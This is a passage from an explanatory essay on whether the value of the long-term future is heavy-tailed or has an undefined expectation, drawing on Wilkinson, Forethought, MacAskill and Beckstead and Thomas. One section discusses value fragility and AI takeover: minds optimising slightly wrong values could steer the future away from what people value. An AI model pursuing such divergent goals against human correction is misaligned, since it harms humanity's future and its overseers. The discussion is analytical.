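Moorhouse and MacAskill's definitions allow scores above 100%, but an expected score above 100% is a problem for MacAskill's comparison between improving the future and preventing extinction. He uses an 80% chance of survival and a value of 10% if we survive, so raising that value to 100% is worth 36 times as much as eliminating the risk of extinction. This calculation treats 100% as the maximum, but in the lognormal example with s equal to 8, replacing an uncertain surviving future with a guaranteed best feasible one would reduce the expected value by almost nine tenths.

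### Games without an average

The average can also fail to exist. The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss you win 2, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chance of winning 2^n is 1/2^n, so each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected value:

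(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, even though every prize is finite. Doubling all the prizes would clearly make the game better, but its expected value would still be infinite, so expected values can't explain why.

A percentile benchmark is finite even when the average is infinite. The 99.99th percentile of the St Petersburg game is 16,384, so a prize of 8,192 scores 50%. A power law with an index a of 1 or less also has an infinite average, but its 99.99th percentile is 10^(4/a), which is 10,000 when a is 1 and 100 million when a is 1/2.

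In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a worse case, the Pasadena game. It also has you toss a coin until it lands heads, but the prizes alternate between gains and losses. Heads on toss n is worth 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. Multiplying each prize by its chance gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. But if we repeatedly take one gain and then four losses, the same terms sum to 0. If we take two gains for each loss, they sum to about 1.04. We can get any total by choosing a suitable order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value, not even an infinite one.

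The game still has a 99.99th percentile, which is about 630. Finding it only requires ordering the prizes by size and adding up their probabilities, not the prizes themselves.

### Settlements that multiply and die out

*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the future itself may be one of these games, so they may matter even though they seem artificial.

Wilkinson begins with a simple argument. If there is any chance, however small, that somebody will one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, the expected value of the future as a whole is undefined, because mixing the Pasadena game with anything else doesn't produce a defined expected value. He doesn't rely on this argument, since we may know that nobody will ever play such a game. Also, even if we should give every outcome some probability, it doesn't follow that we should give some probability to every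 strange probability distribution.

His second argument starts from a distant time, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now, after which we can make no specific predictions. Humanity might survive until then, and might spread into settlements so far apart that the expansion of space cuts them off from one another, so that a disaster in one can't reach the others.

Each year, a settlement has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out. If every year of a settlement's existence has the same value, the total value of the future is proportional to the number of settlement-years across all settlements that ever exist. Wilkinson initially assumes that a settlement-year is equally likely to be good or bad on average.

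The calculation is simplest if settlements are founded and die out at the same rate. Suppose civilisation starts with one settlement, and each settlement founds another once every million years on average and dies out at the same rate. The chance that any settlements remain after T million years is 1/(1 + T), and if any do, there are 1 + T of them on average. After 99 million years, for example, civilisation has a 1% chance of surviving, with an average of 100 settlements if it does.

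The expected number of settlements is therefore always one. Each year adds one settlement-year to the expected total, so over unlimited time the expected total is infinite. But civilisation is certain to die out eventually, so the actual total is always finite.

A civilisation that lasts T million years will have roughly T settlements for much of that time, so its total grows with the square of T. Reaching a total a hundred times larger requires lasting about ten times as long, which is about a tenth as likely. The tail is therefore a power law with an index of 1/2, meaning that the chance of exceeding v falls as v^(−1/2). The probability density falls as v^(−3/2).

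Wilkinson calls this distribution, with its matching tail of bad outcomes, the Aquila game. The good outcomes alone would contribute an infinite amount to the average, and the bad ones would contribute minus infinity. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the game has no expected value. (The 2022 paper gives the density as a constant divided by |v|^(3/2), which becomes infinite at zero. The published version, Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, adds a constant to the denominator to prevent this.)

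The model allows foundings to be more frequent than deaths. If they are 10% more frequent, there is a 9% chance that the settlements never die out, which makes the total infinite, and Wilkinson wants to set infinite outcomes aside. If foundings are 10% less frequent than deaths, the expected total is finite, at 10 million settlement-years in the example. So the Aquila game's tail seems to require foundings and deaths to be exactly equally frequent.

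The balance between foundings and deaths matters less when the rates are uncertain. Suppose you are sure that foundings are less frequent than deaths, but think every founding rate between zero and the death rate is equally likely. The expected total is finite at each of those rates, but it grows so quickly as the founding rate approaches the death rate that the average over all of them is infinite. The tail index is then 1, instead of the 1/2 it would be if the rates were equal.

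### Can physics or shared disasters restore the average?

The most obvious objection is that settlements can't multiply forever, because the resources within humanity's reach are finite. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this for certain, and that if there is any chance that the model is right, the future as a whole still has no expected value. He adds that the Aquila game doesn't need growth to continue forever, since it gives no probability to an infinite total. But it does require that the possible finite totals have no upper limit.

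Being certain of a physical limit on value would make the expected value finite, but not very useful. Suppose value follows a power law with an index of 1/2 and a minimum of 1, and no future can be worth more than C. The average is then 2√C − 1. If C is 10^20, the average is about 200 times the 99.99th percentile, which is 10^8. If the limit is a hundred times higher, the ratio is about 2,000. The expected score therefore depends almost entirely on the limit, and Bostrom's two estimates for the Virgo Supercluster show how uncertain any such limit is.

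A second objection is that some disasters could destroy every settlement at once, however far apart they are. If there were a constant risk of such a disaster, spreading out would no longer bring the risk of extinction close to zero. Wilkinson agrees, but points out that such disasters may be physically impossible. The future is then a gamble between a world where they can happen and one where they can't, and the possibility of the second world is enough to leave the gamble without an expected value.

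Finally, good and bad futures are unlikely to balance exactly. Wilkinson thinks people will probably try to make their descendants happy and are more likely than not to succeed, though he allows that a pessimist might think misery more likely. He therefore describes a skewed Aquila game, in which one tail is heavier than the other by a constant factor. Both tails still have infinite averages, so the skewed game has no expected value either.

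The first two replies both rely on the fact that, in an average, no probability above zero is low enough to remove the problem. Anyone who ignores sufficiently tiny probabilities can avoid it, though doing so has drawbacks of its own.

A one-in-a-million chance that value follows a power law with an index of 1/2 makes the average infinite but hardly moves the 99.99th percentile. If ordinary futures are never worth more than 1,000, the 99.99th percentile is 10,000 when you give the power law a 1% chance and a million when you give it a 10% chance. So a percentile benchmark is always finite, but a tenfold increase in your confidence in one speculative model can make it a hundred times higher.

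### Ranking options without an average

If the future has no expected value, then expected values can't rank any of our options. Wilkinson's example is a choice between two breakfast cereals that has no foreseeable effect on the distant future. The two options are obviously equally good, but their expected values are both undefined, so we can't say they are equal. Expected values also fail to show that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, even if saving the child makes every possible outcome better by the same amount.

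One solution is to shrink extreme outcomes before averaging. In the 2022 paper, Wilkinson considers replacing the size of each outcome with its fourth root and keeping its sign. This changes a tail index of 1/2 to 2, so the average is finite. For the one-sided power law with a minimum of 1, the benchmark falls from 100 million to 100, and the average future scores 2%, as in the second row of the table.

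Since value is by definition what we average when comparing gambles, anyone who adopts this solution is saying that the value of a future is something like the fourth root of its total wellbeing. Wilkinson doesn't adopt it. He cites several arguments that views which add up wellbeing should be neutral about risk, and he worries that we would be choosing our attitude to risk just to avoid an awkward distribution.

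He prefers to extend expected value theory. One existing extension, Relative Expectation Theory, compares two options percentile by percentile and averages the differences. This handles the cereals, where every difference is zero, and the child's life, where every difference is the same positive amount. But it fails when one option is an Aquila game and the other is certain extinction, because the differences are then the game's outcomes. It therefore can't assess efforts to reduce the risk of extinction.

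Another extension, Weak Expectation Theory, values an option at the amount its average payoff would approach over many repetitions. The Aquila game has no such amount because, with a tail index of 1/2, the average of a hundred plays is about a hundred times as spread out as a single play.

Wilkinson's own proposal, which Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, develops at more length, is Invariant Value Theory. List an option's outcomes from worst to best, and write v(P) for the outcome at percentile P, with P running from 0 to 1. Cut off an equal probability ε at each end, add up what remains, and see what the total approaches as ε shrinks to zero:

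invariant value = limit, as ε → 0, of the integral of v(P) from ε to 1 − ε.

If an option has an expected value, this gives the same number. In the symmetric Aquila game, the good and bad outcomes cancel at every stage, so the game is worth 0, the same as extinction.

The skewed game has no finite invariant value. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad, and the size of the outcome follows a power law with an index of 1/2 either way. If we cut off one ten-thousandth of the probability at each end, the total is about 2,000. If we cut off only one hundred-thousandth, it is about 20,000, and it grows without limit as we cut off less. For cases like this, Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the difference between two options, as in Relative Expectation Theory. If the first option's value minus the second's grows without limit as we trim less, the first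 option is better.

This ranks all of his test cases in the intuitive way. It also implies that if the game is skewed towards good outcomes, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that no faithful extension of expected value theory can avoid this conclusion.

He discusses two objections. The first is that trimming both ends equally seems arbitrary, since approaching the top twice as fast as the bottom might give a different answer. He replies that equal trimming is the only method that always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint.

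Second, the extended theory violates independence, one of the four axioms that Moorhouse and MacAskill require. Wilkinson argues that any theory that keeps independence here must give up some other very plausible condition. But without independence, the theorem that Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on no longer guarantees a value function that ranks every gamble by its average.

### Which scores survive

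None of this affects the score of a particular future. That score depends on a gamble with two outcomes, the best feasible future and extinction. Both have finite values, so the gamble has an ordinary expected value, which Wilkinson's theory leaves unchanged.

The probabilities of different scores are still well defined. Under the one-sided power law with an index of 1/2, the median future is worth 4 and scores 4 × 10^(−8), and the chance of a mostly-great future is about 0.014%. These figures depend even more heavily than before on the percentile used as the benchmark, because each nine added to that percentile makes the benchmark a hundred times as good. If the benchmark were instead the average value of the best 0.01% of futures, it would be infinite.

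We lose the expected score, which is infinite on the one-sided power law and undefined in the Aquila game. Wilkinson's theory gives the symmetric game an expected score of 0%. It gives the skewed game no finite score, but it can still rank the options that lead to that game.

MacAskill compares improving the future with preventing extinction by multiplying the chance of survival by the expected score of a surviving future. If that expected score doesn't exist, he could still say that a surviving future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. But that is a claim about the median, and multiplying a median by the chance of survival doesn't give an expected value, so it can't settle the comparison.

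## Is the value of possible futures heavy-tailed?

Toy distributions show how a heavy tail would affect the scores, but not whether the value of the future is heavy-tailed. People arguing about that question often confuse three distributions.

Three different distributions of value could be heavy-tailed. The first covers every possible arrangement of matter. Almost all ways of arranging the atoms in a star system contain nothing of value, so a tiny minority of arrangements holds all of it. The second covers only the uses people are likely to make of resources, and measures the value each use produces per unit of matter or energy. The third covers whole futures, weighted by their probability, and measures the total value of each.

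The fraction of the best depends only on the distribution over whole futures, since the benchmark is a percentile of that distribution. It can have a light tail even when other distributions, such as the one over arrangements of matter, have heavy tails. If only one arrangement of matter in a googol is any good, but civilisations nearly always look for it and find it, then almost every surviving future is near-best. Conversely, if every civilisation used its resources equally well, but the number of galaxies they settled followed a power law, then total value would also follow a power law.

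### Can one missing value ruin a future?

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He imagines minds that lack just one of those values. A mind that never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about what they refer to, might always feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends, without doing either. A mind that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He concludes that leaving out any one of several values could destroy all the value of the future, but he doesn't claim this is true of every human value.

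How bad these omissions are depends on the value function. A future in which a mind replays the best possible experience forever is close to the best one if pleasure is all that matters, but it may have almost no value if variety matters a great deal.

The argument also depends on how hard the mind pursues its goals. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. For example, two people who disagree slightly about the importance of novelty might plan much the same holiday, but if each could redesign a galaxy, the results might have little in common.

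The cases used to show that value is fragile all involve somebody leaving a value off a list, but values that a machine learned from examples might be wrong only in small ways. Someone describing a face in writing might forget to mention nostrils, whereas a system that learns from thousands of photographs is unlikely to leave them out, even if its idea of a face is slightly wrong. But a small error can grow when something optimises for the slightly wrong values. When researchers compute the image that most strongly triggers part of an image-recognition network, they often get noisy patterns instead of a recognisable object.

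It also may be that no single mind will ever determine the future all at once. The world already contains corporations, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep correcting them. If people can correct new errors faster than the errors gain power, the future might be wonderful, though not the best possible. Whether they can is an empirical question, which can't be settled with examples of minds that lack one value.

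*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while people are still defining them, but reasonably robust once defined. On certain assumptions, a world run by something that maximises the right values plus some unrelated goal would still be good. A commenter adds that a world can produce plenty of something without trying to maximise it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide.

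That last point supports "good" more strongly than "near-best". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well-read is useful to him. Bob will own plenty of books, but Alice will probably own far more. Similarly, a civilisation that produced knowledge or beauty only as a means to other ends could be very good and still be worth only a small fraction of the best attainable future.

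### Mistakes that nobody would notice

A future could also lose most of its value even if no machine had the wrong goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill list mistakes that a free and prosperous society might make without anyone in it feeling discontented.

Population is one example. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the best use of fixed resources might be to support a vast number of people who are each less happy than they could be. A small, very happy population would then miss almost all the value. Critical-level views count only wellbeing above some positive level and subtract any shortfall below it. On these views, the small population might be better, and a future full of happy but very short lives could even have negative value.

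A future could also lose much of its potential value through its treatment of digital minds. If people own them like software, the minds might fare much worse than they could have. If they get full voting rights, they might soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. Even a society that cares only about wellbeing might fill the universe with blissful "happiness machines" when what matters is friendship and achievement, or pursue friendship and achievement when what matters is bliss.

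Some mistakes are easier to quantify. Suppose that from 2100 people value each year 2% less than the one before, although they shouldn't. They would accept a gain in the next year that cost half as much in every year from 2300 onwards. Over a million years, the total loss would be about half a million times the gain. (Moorhouse and MacAskill start the losses in 2250, but then even the discounted losses slightly exceed the gain.)

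They don't say which answers to these questions are right, but they argue that there is often no safe option, because a future that is near-best on one view can lose almost all attainable value on another. But we can't infer from the number of possible mistakes how likely people are to make them, or how much value each would lose.

### Should we multiply the factors?

Moorhouse and MacAskill model value as a product of independent factors, and support this with two comparisons. Personal wealth is roughly lognormal, as it would be if it were the product of many factors. Someone whose life is going well in every respect except severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the best lives.

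In the five-factor version, which multiplies the factors, the average future scores 4.9%. If we average the factors instead, it scores about 55%, which makes it mostly great. The low score therefore comes almost entirely from multiplying.

The result also depends on the number of factors. With two, the average future scores 25%, and with ten it scores 0.9%. Nobody knows how many independent ways there are for a future to go wrong, and the number depends partly on how finely one divides them.

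The 0.6% chance of a mostly-great future also depends on the five factors being independent. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get population ethics right. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, the chance rises to 13%.

A common complaint is that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. We can include them by letting one factor, such as whether lives are worth living, run from −1 to 1. When that factor is negative, higher values of the others make the future worse, as a larger population does if everyone in it is miserable. The other factors have to stay at or above zero, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive number, and a future that was terrible in two ways could come out as good. Allowing one negative factor lowers the benchmark only from 0.64 to 0.60, but the average future's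 score falls to 0%.

Even if the model is right, it doesn't produce a heavy tail in the technical sense, because no future can be worth more than 1. To get a tail that spans many orders of magnitude, we need a reason to think some goods are vastly better than others.

### Moral Power Laws

The Moral Power Laws hypothesis concerns the states of the world that people like for their own sake and want to promote, weighted by how strongly they want them. According to the hypothesis, the moral value of these states follows a power law, so a few are many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest. If people's motives shape the long-run future but don't converge on the right values, the future might capture as little as 10^-20 of the value it could have had.

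A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for about 430 rats or nearly 300 million nematode worms. People disagree about which of these would be most valuable, but it would be a coincidence if all three were about equally good. Future technology would add many more options. If computers could eventually use matter 10^20 times as efficiently as brains do, and pleasure is what matters, then a future full of human brains would achieve only a tiny fraction of the attainable value. A future could fall just as far short if diversity matters, because a thousand identical copies of something wonderful may be worth little more than one.

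Critics can reply with a dilemma. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, people will eventually discover them and create the best future. If they don't, value depends on what people care about, so strange goods that almost nobody wants can't be so valuable.

Either half could be wrong. Moral truths might have no influence on what people believe, or only beings with the right senses or concepts might be able to grasp them. Even if value depends on what people care about, people care about different things and can be wrong about what they would want on reflection.

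A better version of the second half is that human values developed on Earth and may not be precise enough to rank one vast mind powered by a star against 10^40 momentary flashes of pleasure. Someone who had heard every argument and was still indifferent would have no reason to think either was many orders of magnitude better.

The hypothesis would also be false if extra happiness had strongly diminishing value, if human brains were about the most efficient way to produce value, or if many futures were incomparable.

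### Are the best uses a thousand times better?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) turns a similar idea into a testable claim, which it calls the Extremity of the Best. The claim is that, assuming no near-term extinction, the typical positive uses that future civilisations are likely to make of resources are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as the very best uses. Efficiency here means the value produced per unit of resource. The very best uses are those within 10% of the maximum efficiency. Typical positive uses are those that produce positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of all likely uses.

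A small chance of uses that are very good, but well short of the best, can be enough to refute the claim. Suppose the best use of some amount of energy produces 10,000 units of value and accounts for 0.5% of likely uses, while every other use produces 1 unit. The typical use is then a ten-thousandth as good as the best, and the claim is true. But if another 1% of uses produce 2,000 units each, the average for typical uses rises to 21, which is more than a thousandth of 10,000, and the claim is false.

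Forethought thinks the best use of matter is probably far better than almost every possible use but, as in its aircraft example, rejects the inference from this to the claim. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is not a working car, but General Motors is still likely to produce one.

Some of the likely uses will have negative value, so an ordinary power law or lognormal, which has only positive values, can't describe all of them. Value probably has a ceiling, because a given amount of energy can support only so much computation. The distribution should also have extra probability at the very top, since some people will try to do as much good as possible, and a little at the very bottom, since a much smaller number may try to do as much harm as possible.

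A heavy-tailed distribution wouldn't be enough to establish the claim, which also depends on the physical ceiling on value. If positive uses followed a power law with a tail index of 2 and a minimum of 1, the typical use would be worth about 2, so the claim would be true if the ceiling were above about 2,000 and false otherwise.

### Evidence from pleasure and pain

Nobody can observe how resources will be used in the future, so the available evidence comes from human experience. This evidence is most relevant if wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, Dostoevsky's comparison implies that the bliss was about 60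 million times as good per second as ordinary life.

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) looked for less exceptional evidence. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and not too rare to matter. In 2019 they surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. After they removed 13 responses that were likely from bots or careless, 97 respondents aged 21 to 64 remained.

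Each person described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated the top few from 0 to 10 with a slider, and then said how many times as intense the most extreme was as the second most extreme. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that if each step down the scale were also twofold, only about six steps would cover a hundredfold range.

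We can use the same answers to estimate a tail index. If the intensity of experiences follows a power law with index a, the chance that somebody's most intense experience is at least r times as intense as their second most intense is r^(−a), however many experiences they recall. A median ratio of 2 implies an index of 1, which is a very heavy tail. With that index, the middle half of the answers should fall between 1.3 and 4. After Gómez-Emilsson and Percy removed ambiguous responses, the middle half ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain.

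But the slider scores imply a much lighter tail. For pleasure, the median scores were 9.6 for the most intense experience and 8.5 for the second, a ratio of only 1.13. Treated the same way, that gives an index of almost 6. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people score their most extreme experiences too close together because the scale ends at 10. People may also exaggerate when they are asked "how many times", and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

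Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people recalling 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. A lognormal distribution matched the survey answers better than a bell curve did at almost every point. This is some evidence against the bell curve, but it doesn't show that the lognormal is correct. The sample was small, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the study a pilot.

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, provides evidence against a heavy-tailed distribution of value. According to the Weber–Fechner law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in physical intensity adds the same amount to felt intensity. Brightness, loudness and weight roughly follow this law, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. If physical stimuli followed a power law, their logarithms would follow an exponential distribution, which has a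 much thinner tail.

Forethought points out that both patterns could hold at once. Pleasure might grow slowly within one kind of experience, while some kinds of experience are vastly better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

We can also ask what people would trade for a better experience. Forethought offers a choice between ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. If you lose the gamble, you get ten neutral years, in which you would be indifferent between being awake and unconscious. A second version replaces the gamble with three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

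Most people would presumably prefer the guarantee, or at least be unsure. That suggests they don't think the best possible experience is more than about a thousand times as good as the best they have had. But they could still think it is many more times as good as an ordinary one. If your best moments are a hundred times as good as an ordinary pleasant one, you could choose the guarantee and still think the best possible experience is 50,000 times as good as an ordinary one.

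People may also be unable to imagine the alternative. Humans didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but it can rarely gain as much that quickly. This may be why it is easier to cause terrible pain than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might feel joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

On other theories of wellbeing, it's hard to know what would count as evidence. If a being appears to want its life a thousand times as strongly as we want ours, its life might be a thousand times as good for it, or we might be measuring its desires on the wrong scale. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it isn't clear how we could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is worth a thousand times as much as appreciating an ordinary sunset. Forethought is agnostic about the Extremity of the Best, which seems right given this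 evidence.

We would learn very little about whole futures from even a perfect survey of human experience. Suppose a few moments hold most of the value in each person's life. If experience has a ceiling, these extremes average out in a large population, so two civilisations with enough such people would still have almost the same average wellbeing. Futures differ mainly in which beings exist, how many there are and what they do with their resources, none of which the survey measured.

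### Dividing the resources

Different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe, and this can keep the value of whole futures from being heavy-tailed even if the best use of resources is extremely good.

Suppose one group controls 30% of all resources and devotes them to the best use, and everybody else's use is a thousandth as efficient. If a best feasible future devotes everything to the best use, this one scores

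0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 30.07%.

A group that devotes 30% of the resources to the best use secures about 30% of the best attainable value, even if everyone else uses their resources only a millionth as efficiently. This holds however extreme the best use is, as long as nobody else produces anything bad.

Suppose instead that one group takes everything, and the group that favours the best use has a 30% chance of winning. Then 30% of surviving futures score 100% and the rest score almost nothing. The average is again about 30%, but the typical future is nearly worthless. Dividing the resources gives an intermediate score instead.

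A score of 10^-20 also requires that almost no resources go to the best use. If the affectable universe has 10^22 stars, people can devote the equivalent of at most 100 of them to that use. One person with unusual values who devoted a thousand stars to it would raise the score tenfold.

However, dividing resources thins the tail only if supporters of the best use usually get a reasonable share. If they get a millionth of the resources in most futures and half in a few, scores will still vary by orders of magnitude, because of differences in who holds power rather than in how good their projects are.

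Division can also lower the benchmark. If the group can never control more than 60% of the resources, but gets close to that in at least one future in ten thousand, then the future in which it controls 30% scores about 50%.

### Trade and threats

Groups may be able to improve on the shares they start with. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the analogy of a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar. The millionaire owns a small part of the world's wealth but can buy most of those coins, because their owners usually care more about the money.

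Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both sides would get a future close to the best by their own standards. If the minority started with 1% of the resources, this trade would raise the future's score on their view from about 1% to nearly 100%.

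Trades like this work because the groups want different things. Some might care about nearby stars and others about distant ones, or some might want resources soon while others would wait. Two groups can also agree on a hybrid good. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise, which might be better for each than splitting the resources evenly.

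The gains from trade are likely to be much smaller between groups that value resources linearly and don't discount the future, since each always has a use for more resources. Their ideals may also be too specific to combine. Forethought gives the example of two people who both want to devote resources to worship, but of different gods. Each could probably strike a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

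If a linear view is correct, its score may therefore depend largely on the share its supporters start with. Forethought guesses that people with the right altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If they are one in 1,000 people overall, they would make up about 1% of that group. Forethought is unsure of this guess because great wealth and better advice might lead many more people to adopt linear goals, including selfish ones.

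MacAskill has estimated the expected value of a surviving future by judgment rather than by calculation from a known distribution. He once put it below 1% of what it could be. After encountering some of these arguments about convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly after more analysis, to between 5% and 10%.

The benefits of trade also depend on nobody resorting to extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world may be far worse than if they had never dealt with each other.

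Even a few such threats could greatly reduce the future's value. Suppose 30% of resources go to the best use and 1% to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does thirty times as much harm as a unit of the best use does good, the future's value would be about zero. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats closely and that little public research exists, partly because publicising the subject might make threats more likely. It thinks that if people could prevent such threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views it considers, but not on linear ones.

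## Is a small chance of the best future worth more than a certain good one?

Common-sense utopia occupies about one solar system, and Forethought estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. On a linear view, a utopia that uses its one star as well as anyone could scores about 10^-22 relative to a future that uses all the stars equally well. This score implies that a gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia if the chance of the best future is above 10^-22.

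The chance of a fair coin landing heads 73 times in a row is about 1.06 × 10^-22. So on the linear view, a gamble that gives humanity the best future if this happens and extinction if it doesn't would be better than a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely.

The common-sense answer is no. Forethought reports the intuition that no future is good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless near-term extinction if the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If that intuition is right, the utopia scores at least 0.1% against any benchmark, which is 10^19 times its score on the linear view.

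Accepting the 73 coin tosses is extreme, but it isn't fanaticism as Wilkinson (2022) defines it in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that having that probability of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than having v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because V only has to be greater than v divided by the probability. But someone who thinks that value rises in proportion to resources until it nears a limit of 10^30 times the value of common-sense utopia would reject fanaticism and still accept the coin tosses.

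### Fifty thousand trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as long and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

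| Trades made | Happy years | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night.

You could accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. Or you could refuse one of the trades, however long a life the devil offers, which they call timidity. A timid theory implies that, however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some prize for which no finite improvement would make up for a slight drop. Finally, you could deny that betterness is transitive and say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the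 first.

These are the only three options. If timidity is false, the devil can always offer a prize big enough to make the next ticket better than the one before it, and in a finite number of steps he can bring the probability of winning as close to zero as he likes. If betterness is also transitive, the final ticket is better than the first.

The fraction would be meaningless if betterness were intransitive. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is at least as good as A, no numbers assigned to the three can match that ranking. For anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, the other two options differ on whether value has an upper limit, with timidity implying that it does and recklessness that it doesn't.

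Timidity has odd results even when the starting option is uncertain. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Now suppose a winning ticket instead saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That seems much better, since a winning ticket saves at worst one life fewer. Suppose we repeat the change, each time multiplying the large prize by ten and taking one life from the small one. After 1,000 rounds, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody otherwise. If a theory is timid about such chances, it implies that this raffle is no better than the original, and so that at least one of the changes is not an improvement.

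The devil's trades only work if the prize can grow without limit, which may not be possible in the affectable universe. Starting from common-sense utopia, 10^22 stars allow only 22 tenfold increases, and after 22 trades the chance of success is still 97.8%. To bring the chance below 0.1% with the same number of stars, the devil would need about 6,900 much less tempting trades, each offering only 0.7% more stars for a 0.1% cut in the chance.

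Someone might refuse such trades unless each one gave them at least 1% more stars. For that person, value grows roughly with the tenth root of resources, and common-sense utopia scores about 0.6%. They would refuse to accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for anything that 10^22 stars could provide, but they would still be a fanatic in principle, because a tenth root has no upper limit. So an argument for fanaticism supports a score of 10^-22 for common-sense utopia only if we also assume that value is proportional to resources.

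### Why accept fanaticism?

Wilkinson asks how you would spend $2,000 on charity. You could buy bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. According to expected value theory, funding the research is better even if that chance is one in 10^100, and a fanatic would agree.

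Most people recoil from this, but Wilkinson gives the reaction little weight because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

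He also offers arguments that don't assume expected value theory. One is a version of the devil's trades, but he admits that people may find it easier to refuse a trade than to accept fanaticism.

A second argument starts from a principle he calls Scale Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every outcome of both by the same positive number. Suppose you think a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain, but no one-in-a-million chance is better than saving a thousand for certain, however many lives it might save. Multiplying every outcome by a thousand then reverses your preference, even though the probabilities and the relative sizes of the outcomes stay the same.

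You could avoid the reversal by saying that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is no better than the smallest certain good. But this implies that somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

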